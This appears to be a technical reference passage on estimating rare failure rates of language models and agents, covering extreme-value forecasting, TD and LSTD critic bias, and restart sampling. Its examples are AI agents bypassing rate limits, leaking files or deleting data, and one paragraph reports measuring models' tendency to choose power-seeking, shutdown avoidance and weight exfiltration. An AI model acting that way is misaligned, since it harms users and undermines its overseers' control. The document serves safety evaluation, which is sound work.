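An underestimate can hide a real danger, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wasted auditing, as Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They propose a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty for underestimates, and the score stays finite even when an estimate is zero. In their experiments on small transformers, the best method depended on the size of that penalty. When it was heavy, a method that tended to overestimate could beat a less biased one. This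 is a reasonable argument for accepting some upward bias in a safety estimate, provided the developer knows the direction of the bias.

### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

A deployed model may receive millions of times as many queries as its developer tested. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for part of this difference by learning more from each query than whether its answer was harmful. Even a query that gets a safe answer has some probability of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. If a developer can measure these probabilities, a test with no failures still shows how likely each query was to produce one.

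Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts how these extremes grow with the number of queries. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extends the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, justifies this because the upper tails of many distributions approach the form of a Gumbel distribution.

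As a simplified example of what the line implies, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the top query in 1,000 has one in 100,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −5, a factor of 5/6. The forecast multiplies it by 5/6 again for each further tenfold increase in queries, which gives about −4.2 for the top query in 10,000 and −3.5 for the top query in 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce the harmful output about once in 3,000 tries.

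Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model generated 100,000 queries for each, and they measured how likely several Claude models were to give one specific harmful answer. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast three quantities: the elicitation probability of the worst query, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the cumulative failure probability, which is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of only the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

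| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| At least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel method is clearly better, but an error of 1.3 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 20. For the worst query, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. An estimator that erred equally in both directions would be too low about half the time, so the Gumbel forecasts tend to overestimate the risk. In a separate experiment on allocating effort between two attacking models, the overestimates were larger for longer-range forecasts.

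The method did better on misaligned actions. Jones and colleagues measured these with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving the model's own weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and forecast the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned option. The average absolute error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. They caution that a model's answers may not match what it does when free to act.

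These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries, which would be false if an attacker adapted to the model. They also assume that the tail already has its final shape within the test. A test of 1,000 queries cannot confirm what happens beyond the top one in 1,000, so, as in Singh and Singh's problem, an assumption about the tail supplies the information that the data lack. Ten points determine the line, so an unusual test set can shift it considerably. The largest deployments in the experiments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, so a forecast for billions of queries would extrapolate further than the experiments did.

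Jones and colleagues needed little compute to find the elicitation probabilities only because they mostly measured the probability of one fixed text, which a model can compute in a single pass. When they accepted any answer that contained a telling keyword, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. That comes to over a million samples per substance if every query received the full number. The forecasts of the worst query were still good, with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten. For an agent, the equivalent would be 100 complete runs of every task, because a leak or a deletion can result from many sequences of actions and no single pass through the model gives its total probability.

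## Do loops in an agent's behaviour make TD and LSTD biased?

Most agents loop, for example by rerunning a failing test, reopening a file, or asking again for a permission they gave back. Averaging outcomes over complete runs gives an unbiased estimate however many loops the runs contain. A critic trained by LSTD with one table entry per state can be biased when it estimates the number of violations in a run or a discounted risk, but it is unbiased for the undiscounted probability of ending in failure if the log consists of a fixed number of complete runs. TD(0) is generally biased in all of these cases.

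### Chains without loops

Suppose an agent attaches a confidential file to an email with probability $q$, and then sends that email without checking it with probability $r$. The failure probability is $qr$, and LSTD estimates it by multiplying the two observed frequencies. This estimate is unbiased because the two frequencies are uncorrelated. The first determines how many emails the second is calculated from, but the second averages $r$ however many there are, so the product averages $qr$.

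Grünewälder and Obermayer prove that LSTD is unbiased at every state of any chain without loops. They write the value of a state as a sum over all possible paths, then apply the same reasoning to each step of a path, working backwards from the last. The argument fails when a run can return to a state, because the outcome of one visit then affects how many more visits there will be.

They also prove that, without loops, no unbiased estimator has a lower mean squared error than LSTD. The starting states and the numbers of moves between states contain all the information in a log about the transition probabilities. All logs with the same starts and counts are equally likely, so any further detail is noise. Averaging the first-visit Monte Carlo estimate over all these logs removes the noise and gives the optimal unbiased estimator.

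For example, suppose one run starts with a draft, reaches the state "file attached" and fails, while another run starts in "file attached" and finishes safely. The Monte Carlo estimate for the draft state is 1, since only the failed run visited it. If the two runs swapped endings, the transition counts would be the same, but the Monte Carlo estimate would be 0. The average of the two estimates is 1/2, which is also the LSTD estimate. In chains without loops, the LSTD estimate always equals this average.

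### An agent that retries

Another of Grünewälder and Obermayer's examples can describe an agent that breaks a rule whenever it retries. The agent attempts a task, and with probability $p$ it bypasses a rate limit in order to try again. Otherwise it finishes. After each violation it is in a retry state, which always leads to a new attempt. The quantity of interest is the expected number of violations still to come, which is the same from both states:

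$$V=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $p=0.01$, this is about 0.0101.

If $n$ runs contain $K$ retries in total, LSTD estimates $p$ as $K/(K+n)$ and therefore $V$ as $K/n$. This is unbiased at the attempt state, which every run visits. The retry state has the same estimate, but only if the log contains at least one retry. Logs without retries would have contributed zeros to the average, so leaving them out raises it:

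$$E\!\left[\frac{K}{n}\,\middle|\,K\ge 1\right]=\frac{V}{1-(1-p)^n}.$$

The bias depends on how likely the log is to contain a retry. For $p=0.01$:

| Runs | Chance that the log contains a retry | Average estimate at the retry state, divided by the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.58 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1.007 |

The estimate is 58% too high with 100 runs and less than 1% too high with 500. The chance that a state is missing from the log falls exponentially with the number of runs, and so does this bias.

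Developers usually investigate a state because it has turned up in the log, and for them the estimate is too high on average. It would be right on average if they always reported a number for the retry state, entering zero when no retry occurred.

A different estimate of $p$ can't solve the problem. The retry state always leads to the attempt state, so the Bellman equation requires both to have the same value. Suppose there is one run, and let $f(i)$ be the estimate after $i$ retries. For this to be unbiased at the attempt state whatever $p$ is, we need

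$$(1-p)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}f(i)\,p^i=\frac{p}{1-p}=(1-p)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}i\,p^i.$$

Two power series that agree for every $p$ have the same coefficients, so $f(i)=i$. This is the LSTD estimate, which is biased at the retry state, so no estimator that satisfies the Bellman equation can be unbiased at both states.

Grünewälder and Obermayer conclude that when a chain has loops, estimators that obey the Bellman equation can be unbiased at every state only in special cases. This is because the average for each state covers only the logs in which that state appeared. These logs differ from state to state, but the Bellman equation links the estimates for different states.

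The optimal unbiased estimator avoids the bias by violating the equation. After one run with $i$ retries, its estimate is $i$ at the attempt state but $i-1$ at the retry state, even though the agent's future is the same from both. It has to ignore the violation that first brought the agent to the retry state. With $n$ runs, averaging over all logs with the same counts gives

$$\frac{K}{n}-1\Big/\binom{n+K-1}{K}$$

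at the retry state. If 100 runs contain one retry, LSTD estimates 0.01 and the unbiased estimator gives 0. If they contain two, the estimates are 0.02 and 0.0198. Nearly all of LSTD's bias therefore comes from logs with exactly one retry.

Removing the bias isn't worth it here, because it increases the overall error. For $p=0.01$ and 100 runs, the root mean squared error is about 0.0101 for LSTD and 0.0126 for the unbiased estimator. The unbiased estimator is also hard to compute in general, because the direct method goes through every possible rearrangement of the log. Grünewälder and Obermayer left finding an efficient algorithm as an open problem.

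### Discounted risks

Loops can also bias LSTD at a state that every run visits, if the critic discounts. Suppose an agent waits with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise fails. It eventually fails with probability 1, but a critic with discount factor $\gamma$ assigns a lower value to a later failure. A run with $i$ waits has a discounted outcome of $\gamma^i$, and the true discounted risk is the average of this outcome over runs, $(1-p)/(1-\gamma p)$.

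After one run with $i$ waits, LSTD estimates $p$ as $i/(i+1)$ and the discounted risk as

$$\frac{1}{1+(1-\gamma)i}.$$

For a run with two waits and $\gamma=1/2$, the LSTD estimate is 1/2, while the run's discounted outcome is 1/4. Grünewälder and Obermayer show by induction that the LSTD estimate is never below $\gamma^i$, the discounted outcome of a run with $i$ waits. Since $\gamma^i$ is the Monte Carlo estimate, which is unbiased, LSTD is too high on average whenever $\gamma$ is less than 1. With $\gamma=p=1/2$, LSTD averages 0.773 against a true value of 0.667.

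The LSTD estimate is in effect an average over hypothetical runs with zero or more waits, averaging $i$. When waits are counted without discounting, only that average matters, so the hypothetical runs add no bias. With discounting, the short runs raise the estimate by more than the long ones lower it. Grünewälder and Obermayer prove that no estimate of $p$ that does not depend on the discount factor can remove the bias for every $p$ and $\gamma$.

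Whether the biased estimator is worse depends on the chain. With one run and $\gamma=p=1/2$, Grünewälder and Obermayer calculate a mean squared error of 0.072 for LSTD and 0.127 for the optimal unbiased estimator. Raising $p$ to 0.99 reverses the order, with errors of 0.0219 for LSTD and 0.0129 for the unbiased estimator. The true discounted risk is then about 0.020, but LSTD's average estimate is 0.074.

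This bias shrinks more slowly than the one at the retry state. It falls roughly as $1/n$. For $\gamma=p=1/2$ it is about $0.15/n$, which after 100 runs is about 0.2% of the true value. It is separate from the gap between a discounted risk and a failure probability, which does not shrink with more data.

### TD(0) lags behind the data

TD(0) is biased even without loops, because its estimates depend on the starting guesses. With a constant step size $\alpha$, a state's starting guess still has weight $(1-\alpha)^k$ after $k$ updates. For $\alpha=0.1$ and 20 updates, the weight is 12%. The state's estimate also depends on the starting guesses of later states.

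Grünewälder and Obermayer remove this bias from loop-free chains with two changes to TD(0). The first update of each state uses a step size of 1, which overwrites the starting guess. If the next state has no data yet, the algorithm updates that state first. They prove that the modified TD(0) is unbiased on these chains. In their experiments on randomly generated loop-free chains, the modified version performed little differently from the original. Those experiments used step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the first visit to a state already overwrote its starting guess.

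In a loop, overwriting the starting guess is not enough. Merge the two states of the retrying agent into one, so that each retry causes a violation and returns the agent to the same state. Start with a guess of 0 and use step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At each retry, the target is one violation plus the current guess, so it is always exactly 1 above the guess. The $j$-th update therefore raises the guess by only $1/j$. When the run ends, one more update moves the guess part of the way towards 0. After $i$ retries, the estimate is

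$$\frac{i}{i+1}\left(1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1i\right).$$

The unbiased Monte Carlo estimate is $i$, the number of violations observed. The TD(0) estimate is 0.5 after a run with one violation, 2.7 after one with ten, and 5.1 after one with a hundred. With $p=0.9$, the expected number of violations is 9, but the TD(0) estimate after one run averages 2.0.

This is a finite-sample bias, but removing it can take an impractical amount of data. If the developer records a fixed number $N$ of steps, the average gap between the estimate and the truth shrinks roughly as $N^{-(1-p)}$. With $p=0.9$, halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many steps. After a million steps, the estimate would still average about 6.9 instead of 9. Larger step sizes shorten the lag but make the estimate noisier.

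LSTD has no such lag, because it solves the equation directly. On the single run above, its estimate is $i$, the same as the Monte Carlo estimate.

### Failure probabilities are an exception

Grünewälder and Obermayer write in their summary that LSTD is biased at some state of any chain with loops. This is true of the expected number of violations in the retry example. But for an undiscounted probability of ending in failure, table-based LSTD on a fixed number of complete runs is unbiased at every visited state, even if the chain has loops. As before, the average for each state covers only the logs in which it appears. This result and the proof sketched below are original to this reference.

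The two-state agent from the first section, which moves from A to B with probability $p$ and back with probability $b$, provides a check. Suppose $n$ runs start in A and make $K$ visits to B, and $m$ of them fail. The log then contains $K$ moves from A to B, $n-m$ from A to a safe finish, $K-m$ from B to A, and $m$ from B to failure. Putting these frequencies into the Bellman equation gives the LSTD estimate at B:

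$$\hat u(B)=\frac{m\,(K+n-m)}{K\,n}.$$

For two runs and $p=b=1/2$, we can work out the average exactly:

| Outcome of the two runs | Probability | Average LSTD estimate at B |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 1/9 | 1 |
| One fails | 4/9 | 7/8 |
| Neither fails, but at least one visits B | 7/36 | 0 |
| Neither visits B | 1/4 | no estimate |

The first three rows contribute $1/9+7/18+0=1/2$. Dividing by 3/4, the probability that at least one run visits B, gives exactly 2/3, the true failure probability from B.

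The general proof uses the last move out of each state. Place the runs one after another, and for every visited state note where the agent went the last time it left. Following these last moves from state to state always leads forwards in the log, so it can never loop, and it must end at failure or at a safe finish. The first section used this log of three runs:

- Run 1: A, B, A, safe finish
- Run 2: A, B, failure
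- Run 3: A, safe finish

The last move from B led to failure, in run 2, and the last move from A led to a safe finish, in run 3. In graph theory terms, these last moves form a forest in which B's root is failure and A's root is a safe finish.

The LSTD estimate for a state is the probability, given the transition counts, that the state's root is at failure. All logs with the same starts and counts are equally likely, and each possible forest occurs in the same number of these logs if we treat repeated moves as distinct. In the example, A has four moves out, two to B and two to a safe finish, and B has two, one to A and one to failure. There are eight ways to choose one last move from each state. Two of these go from A to B and back to A, which is impossible for last moves, so six remain. B's root is at failure in four of the six, and A's in two. These proportions, 2/3 and 1/3, equal the LSTD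 estimates. The Markov chain tree theorem guarantees the same agreement in any chain where every run ends.

It remains to show that a visited state $s$ has its root at failure with probability $u(s)$. Suppose each state has a deck of cards, and each card names a next state drawn at random from the true transition probabilities. Whenever a run leaves a state, it takes the top card from that state's deck. Changing the order in which the runs take turns may change which run gets which card, but together the runs still use the same cards from each deck, so the last card used from each deck is the same.

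So we can pause every run when it first reaches $s$, let the other runs finish, and then let the paused runs finish one at a time. The last paused run makes the last move out of $s$, and no other run moves afterwards, so the root of $s$ is where this run ends. This run continues from $s$ using only unused cards, so it fails with probability $u(s)$. The LSTD estimate, averaged over all logs that contain $s$, must equal this probability.

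The proof works because a failure probability depends only on where a run ends. The number of violations and a discounted risk depend on what happened along the way, so estimates of them can be biased. Grünewälder and Obermayer proved that LSTD is unbiased in some looping cases, such as an undiscounted value at the start state, and suspected that there was a deeper reason. The reordering of the runs provides such a reason for failure probabilities.

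Their optimality theorem now applies as well. The LSTD estimate depends on the log only through its counts, so if it is unbiased, it must be the optimal unbiased estimator. This holds for the three-run log, which is one of nine logs with the same counts. In three of them, a single run visits B twice and then fails, so the first-visit Monte Carlo estimate at B is 1. In the other six, two runs visit B and one of them fails, so the estimate is 1/2. The average over all nine is 2/3, which is the LSTD estimate. LSTD equals the plain count at the start state, so any gain must come at later states such as B.

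The result holds only for the plain LSTD estimate, and only if the true chain satisfies the Markov assumption for the states in the table. Adding a constant to the transition counts, as Wang and Wei do, introduces a bias. Neither TD(0) nor a neural-network critic has this guarantee.

### Sampling each state a fixed number of times

The guarantee also depends on how the developer collects the data. Suppose they save several intermediate states, restart the agent a fixed number of times from each, and record only the next move. This covers rare states as well as common ones, and every transition frequency is unbiased. But the failure probabilities that LSTD calculates from these frequencies are biased if there are loops.

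When the data contain two moves from A and two from B, with $p=b=1/2$, there is a 1 in 16 chance that both moves from A lead to B and both moves from B lead to A. The estimated chain then never ends, and LSTD has no unique solution. In the remaining cases, the estimate averages 0.644 at B (true value 0.667) and 0.356 at A (true value 0.333). With 100 moves from each state, the bias at B shrinks to about 0.0007.

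The opposite happens with complete runs. Grünewälder and Obermayer point out that the transition frequencies can then be biased while the values are not. For the retrying agent with $p=0.9$, the frequency of retries in a single run averages only 0.74, because every run must end with an attempt that leads to no retry. Yet the estimated number of violations averages exactly 9, the true value. If the developer instead samples 100 separate attempts, the frequency averages 0.9, but the estimated number of violations averages about 10.2. (This leaves out the very rare samples in which every attempt leads to a retry.)

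The estimate is 13% too high because $p/(1-p)$ gets steeper as $p$ rises, so equal errors above and below the true $p$ don't cancel. At $p=0.95$ the expected number of violations is 19, which is 10 above the true value, while at $p=0.85$ it is 5.7, only 3.3 below. With complete runs, the frequency is underestimated by exactly enough to offset this effect.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) analysed the fixed-count case for discounted rewards in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. They treated the number of observed moves from each state as given, so the transition frequencies were unbiased. Calculating values from these frequencies requires inverting a matrix, and this nonlinear step creates the bias. According to their approximation, the bias falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observations of the least-sampled state-action pair. The standard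 deviation falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, so with enough data the noise is much larger than the bias.

They measured both on records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order company. A customer's state was one of 64 combinations of how recently, how often and how expensively the customer had bought. A state's value was the expected discounted profit. They split the data into 100 parts, estimated the average value from each part, and compared these estimates with the one from all the data. They repeated the split ten times.

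| Discount factor | Average size of bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12% | 3.57% |
| 0.98 | 0.42% | 3.33% |
| 0.996 | 2.38% | 5.26% |

The bias in Mannor and colleagues' results was always smaller than the noise, but each part contained about 1.6 million observations, so the results don't show that the bias is negligible in a small test of an agent. The bias also grew about twentyfold as the discount factor approached 1. A discount factor close to 1 gives more weight to the distant future, where errors in the transition frequencies have built up over many steps. Errors can build up in the same way in an undiscounted chain if the agent is likely to loop many times before it finishes.

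A developer can still get unbiased failure probabilities by restarting the agent from saved states if they fix the number of restarts from each state in advance and let every restarted run continue until it fails or finishes safely. The proof for complete runs doesn't require them all to start in the same state. The drawback is that the agent has to carry out all the remaining steps after each restart, instead of the single move that would otherwise be recorded.

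## When does a critic need fewer data than counting?

A critic can need far fewer data than counting if it uses evidence that a count ignores, such as runs that started elsewhere and later reached the same state, runs that stopped early, or restarts in the middle of a task. But if a developer has only complete runs and wants the average failure rate over the tasks in the log, a critic trained by LSTD gives exactly the same answer as the count.

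### The overall failure rate from complete runs

A linear critic predicts the failure probability of a working state as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, called the intercept. Its prediction $v$ equals 1 at failure and 0 at a safe finish. For each feature, LSTD requires the differences $v(s')-v(s)$, multiplied by the feature's value in $s$, to sum to zero over all moves in the log. The intercept acts as a feature that always equals 1, so one of these equations is

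$$\sum_{\text{moves } s\to s'}\bigl(v(s')-v(s)\bigr)=0.$$

Within a single run, the prediction for each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, which leaves the run's outcome (1 or 0) minus the prediction for its starting state. If $x$ of the $n$ runs fail, adding up all the runs gives

$$x-\sum_{i=1}^{n}v(s_0^{(i)})=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v(s_0^{(i)})=\frac{x}{n},$$

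where $s_0^{(i)}$ is the starting state of run $i$. The critic's average prediction over the observed starts is the raw fraction of failures. This derivation is original to this reference.

The identity holds even without the Markov assumption or informative features. For example, the critic in the first section that assigns one number to both A and B is wrong about B, but its estimate on the log of three runs is 1/3, which is the fraction of runs that failed.

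A neural network with a constant term in its output layer satisfies the same identity if it uses a standard loss, such as squared error with a linear output, has no penalty on its weights, and is trained on the log until it fully converges. In practice training usually stops earlier, so the identity holds only approximately. Discounting breaks the identity, and so does giving extra weight to moves shortly before a failure.

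Such a critic's estimate of the overall failure rate therefore has the same variance as the count, so it needs just as many runs. If 2,000 complete runs contain no failures, the critic's average prediction at the start is zero, no matter how many intermediate steps it was trained on.

In the tabular case without discounting, LSTD and first-visit Monte Carlo agree at a state if no run can reach any of its possible later states without passing through it first. Singh and Sutton proved this as Theorem 5 of their paper on eligibility traces, and Grünewälder and Obermayer call the condition the full-information criterion. In the two-state example, the two methods agree at A, which meets the criterion because every run starts there. B doesn't meet it, because a run can return to A after B, and every run visits A before it reaches B.

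The telescoping argument also explains this result. Removing the part of each run before its first visit to the state leaves a set of complete runs that start there. Under the criterion, these runs include every move that affects the state's LSTD estimate, so the estimate must equal the fraction of them that fail, which is the first-visit count.

The identity fixes only the critic's average prediction over the observed starts. The critic can still raise its prediction for one task and lower it for another, and these individual predictions can be much more accurate than separate counts for each task.

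### Runs that merge

How much more accurate they are depends on how often runs from different starts reach the same states. Cheikhi and Russo measure this with the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a state $s$ and a possible later state $s'$, they first define

$$C(s,s')=\frac{\text{expected visits to }s'\text{ after a visit to }s}{\text{expected visits to }s'}.$$

If only one in a hundred visits to $s'$ comes after a visit to $s$, then $C(s,s')=0.01$, and 99% of the evidence about $s'$ comes from visits that did not follow $s$. The coefficient $C(s)$ is a weighted average of these ratios over all states that can follow $s$, including $s$ itself. Each state's weight is proportional to the number of times a run from $s$ is expected to visit it, multiplied by the variance of the true value after the next move. States where the next move can change the run's prospects a lot therefore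 count for more.

Cheikhi and Russo prove that, as the log grows, the ratio of the tabular TD estimate's mean squared error to the Monte Carlo estimate's approaches the coefficient $C(s)$. The tabular TD estimate is the same as LSTD's. If $C(s)$ is 0.1, the critic needs a tenth as many runs as Monte Carlo for the same accuracy.

Their shop with 100 web pages and one checkout page has a close counterpart for agents. Suppose a developer tests 100 kinds of task equally often. Each kind leads to the same risky permission with probability $c$, and an agent that holds the permission fails with probability $r$. No other route leads to failure. The coefficient for each kind of task is

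$$C=\frac{r(1-c)+(1-r)/100}{1-rc}.$$

In every row of the following table, the agent fails once in 10,000 runs.

| Chance of taking the permission | Chance of failing once it has it | Coefficient | Reduction in runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.011 | 92 times |
| 1% | 1% | 0.020 | 50 times |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.11 | 9 times |
| 0.02% | 50% | 0.50 | 2 times |

Merging helps most when the rare part of the failure comes after the runs merge. In the first row, runs from all 100 kinds of task provide evidence about what the agent does with the permission. In the last row, the rare event is taking the permission, and the developer has to estimate how often that happens separately for each kind of task.

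In the first row, LSTD needs about 1.1 million runs in total to reach a 10% relative error for every kind of task, while separate counts need 100 million. But those 1.1 million runs contain only about 110 failures, so the average failure rate over all tasks also has a relative error of about 10%, and the critic cannot reduce that error.

Loops alone give a critic little advantage over counting. For state B of the two-state agent with $p=b=1/2$, the coefficient is 3/4, because runs that never visit B supply some of the evidence about A. With $p=0.01$ and $b=0.99$, it is 0.9999, because almost all the uncertainty is then about what happens at B itself, and runs that never visit B provide no evidence about that.

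Cheikhi and Russo also simulated runs that pass through a series of layers with five states each. Each move leads to a random state in the next layer and yields a random reward, and a state's value is the expected total reward still to come. With 2,000 logged runs of 120 steps each, TD's mean squared error for a starting state was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. The coefficient predicts this ratio if the runs are split equally among the five starting states and soon mix.

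The gain was much larger for the difference in value between two starting states, where TD's mean squared error was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. Once runs from the two states reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both runs, so any error in that estimate cancels in the subtraction. Monte Carlo estimates the two values from separate runs, whose errors do not cancel. Its error for the difference grew in proportion to the length of the runs, while TD's stayed constant. Cheikhi and Russo prove that TD's error is at most proportional to the crossing time, which is roughly the number of steps before one run reaches a state that the other has visited.

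A failure probability has no rewards that add up over a run, so its Monte Carlo error does not grow with run length in this way, but the cancellation still helps. In the second section's example, confirming that safety training had halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 took about 470,000 runs of each version. Suppose the training halves the rate only by making the agent take the permission in 5% of runs instead of 10%. A developer could detect that change with about 430 runs of each version, even if none of them failed. This works only if both versions behave the same way once they have the permission, and safety training may well change that behavior.

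In another experiment, Cheikhi and Russo kept runs from different starts apart for a chosen number of steps before they met. TD's gain over Monte Carlo shrank the later the runs met, and when they met only at the end, the two methods gave identical estimates. Describing states in more detail also reduces the gain. If the shop's checkout state includes the page each visitor came from, there are 100 separate checkout states and no data to pool across them. A full transcript is an extreme case of such detail, but a coarser description risks merging states that are not truly alike.

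### Learning from short runs

TD can learn from unfinished runs, which matters when runs are long and lets a developer gather short runs from many parts of a task.

Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, study a critic that learns in rounds. In each round, the developer starts $n$ short runs from every state. Each run yields the rewards collected on the way plus the old prediction for the state where it stopped, and the average over the $n$ runs becomes the starting state's new prediction. Pan and Schölkopf prove that after many rounds the variance of a prediction is no larger than that of a Monte Carlo estimate from $n$ complete runs. For a fixed total number of steps, many rounds of short runs also give predictions with no more variance than one round of long runs.

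The reduction in variance depends on where the short runs stop. If 100 runs from one state stop in 100 different states, and each of those has its own estimate from 100 other runs, the average indirectly uses 10,000 runs. If all 100 stop in the same state, the average uses only the 100 runs from that state, and the variance does not fall. In the shop, a shared checkout page helps because it collects data from every design, whereas in Pan and Schölkopf's rounds each state gets the same number of runs however many other states lead to it.

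Cheng and Weare show how large the advantage of short runs can become for rare events. Their test chain has $n$ states in a row, and each step either stays put or moves to a neighbouring state. A run ends when it reaches either end of the row. We can call the left end safe and the right end a failure. The chain tends to linger in three regions, or wells, one at each end and one in the middle. Two ridges separate the wells, and a chain on a ridge tends to slide back into a well. A run that starts next to the safe end has to cross both ridges to fail, which becomes harder as $n$ grows.

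They gave LSTD $10n^3$ single moves, each from a starting state chosen uniformly among the working states. The variance of its estimates, divided by the square of the true value, grew more slowly than $n^3$. For Monte Carlo, this relative variance grew exponentially. Simulations with 30,000 repetitions agreed well with the formula for LSTD's variance. Applied to the state next to the safe end, their formulas give these approximate figures:

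| States | Failure probability | Moves given to LSTD | LSTD's relative error | Moves needed to match it by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 120 | 80,000 | 11% | 130,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 4,200 | 640,000 | 9% | 10 million |
| 80 | 1 in 3.6 million | 5.1 million | 6% | 22 billion |

The last column assumes complete runs that all start from the state in question. At 20 states the gain is small, but at 80 states counting needs about 4,000 times as many moves. Cheng and Weare found the same pattern for the expected length of a run. With 80 states, a run from the middle takes more than 20 million steps on average, which is longer than LSTD's whole data set.

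This is possible because each step towards failure is fairly common. Every move to a neighbour has a probability of at least 13%, and failure is rare only because a run has to make many such moves against the general drift. A developer can estimate each local probability from a modest number of moves and combine them with the Bellman equation.

Cheng and Weare explain that this works because sampling errors are much more benign than the worst case considered in the standard analysis of linear equations. In that worst case, small errors in the transition frequencies could grow enormously when LSTD solves for the values. But the variance of an observed frequency is at most proportional to the true probability, so the frequencies of very unlikely moves have small errors, and an impossible move never appears in the data.

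They prove that LSTD's relative variance grows no faster than $n^3$ under three assumptions:

- Every working state receives at least some fixed fraction of an equal share of the starts.
- A run can get from any working state to any other state through moves whose probabilities stay above a fixed threshold as the number of states grows.
- Jumps between distant states are very unlikely, and their probability falls rapidly with distance.

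An agent could easily violate the assumption about moves above a threshold. Suppose it can delete a database only by mistyping one command, which happens once in 100,000 attempts. To estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%, the developer has to observe about 10 million attempts, because no sequence of more common moves leads to the mistake. Short runs help when failure requires a series of fairly ordinary steps. For the mistyped command, they can still reduce the compute each attempt takes, but not the number of attempts.

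The length of the short runs, called the lag time, also matters. In a slower version of the chain, with 40 states and moves one fifth as likely, the chain usually stays where it is at each step. LSTD's relative variance was lowest with a lag of about 30 steps, both for failure probabilities and for run lengths. With much longer lags, LSTD approaches Monte Carlo and loses its advantage. This comparison fixes the number of short runs, and a run of 30 steps can take 30 times as much computation as a single step. A developer with a limit on total steps may therefore do better with a shorter lag.

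### Where the runs start

These results depend heavily on the uniform choice of starting states. With 80 states, one start in 78 is right next to the failure state. The data therefore contain many failures, about 17,000 in 5.1 million moves, even though a run that begins next to the safe end fails only once in 3.6 million tries.

Cheng and Weare repeated the experiment with starts drawn from the chain's natural distribution, which is how often it would visit each working state if it ran forever. This time, LSTD's relative variance grew exponentially too. With 80 states and the same 5.1 million moves, LSTD usually produced no estimate because its equations had no unique solution.

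The cause is a lack of data on the ridges. Under the natural distribution, the least visited state receives on average only about 1.5 of the 5.1 million starts, and its neighbours receive not many more. The chance that at least one state on the ridges receives none is roughly 88%. When that happens, LSTD cannot connect the two sides, even with millions of observations in the wells.

Cheng and Weare drew these starting points independently, and they expect somewhat different results for short runs cut from one long run. An ordinary log of an agent would still contain many records of routine work and very few of the states that lead to failure. The large gain from a critic therefore requires data from states that ordinary runs seldom reach.

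Restarts can supply these data. Suppose an agent fails only after passing ten stages. It passes each with probability 1/4 and otherwise finishes safely, so it fails about once in a million runs. Among 10,000 ordinary runs, about ten would reach the sixth stage, and most likely none would reach the ninth. LSTD's estimate of the failure probability at the start would equal the fraction of runs that failed, which would almost certainly be zero.

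If the developer instead restarts the agent 1,000 times at each stage and records only whether it passes to the next, the product of the ten observed pass rates has a relative error of about 17%. This takes 10,000 short runs, while counting would need about 35 million complete runs to reach the same error. The estimate is unbiased because this task has no loops and the restarts are independent.

The developer first needs states to restart from. One way to get them is to save the state of every run that reaches a late stage, restart from those states, and save the state of any new run that gets further. If ten runs reach the sixth stage, 1,000 restarts from them would produce about 250 states at the seventh. All 250 would descend from the same ten runs, so if those ten differ in ways that affect later stages, the uncertainty is larger than it would be with 1,000 independent restarts. The developer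 can also build a late state by hand, but it may lack something that a real run would have produced.

Because critical states are scarce, a critic's errors on them are also hard to notice. Rare states contribute little to an average error, a problem that *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) describes in molecular simulations. If a critic predicts zero for states that make up 0.1% of the log and lead to failure half the time, those states add only 0.00025 to its mean squared error.

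Short runs also make a critic's error harder to measure, because most of them stop before the outcome is known. *An exact multiple-time-step variational formulation for the committor and the transition rate* (2025) notes that the usual formula for estimating the critic's mean squared error is then unavailable. A critic trained only on short runs can satisfy the Bellman equation on its data even though its developer cannot directly measure how far its predictions are from the truth.

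*Pharos* (2026) uses restarts to check a learned committor. It launches independent runs from chosen test states, counts how many reach each end first, and compares the fractions with the predictions. The count includes only runs that reach one of the two ends, so a time limit could bias it in the way described earlier. For an agent, this check needs the fewest runs in states where failure is fairly likely. If the true probability is 1/2, 100 complete restarts measure it to within about five percentage points (one standard error). But checking a prediction of one in a million takes as many runs as measuring any other failure rate that low.

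## Which errors stay in a critic however much data it sees?

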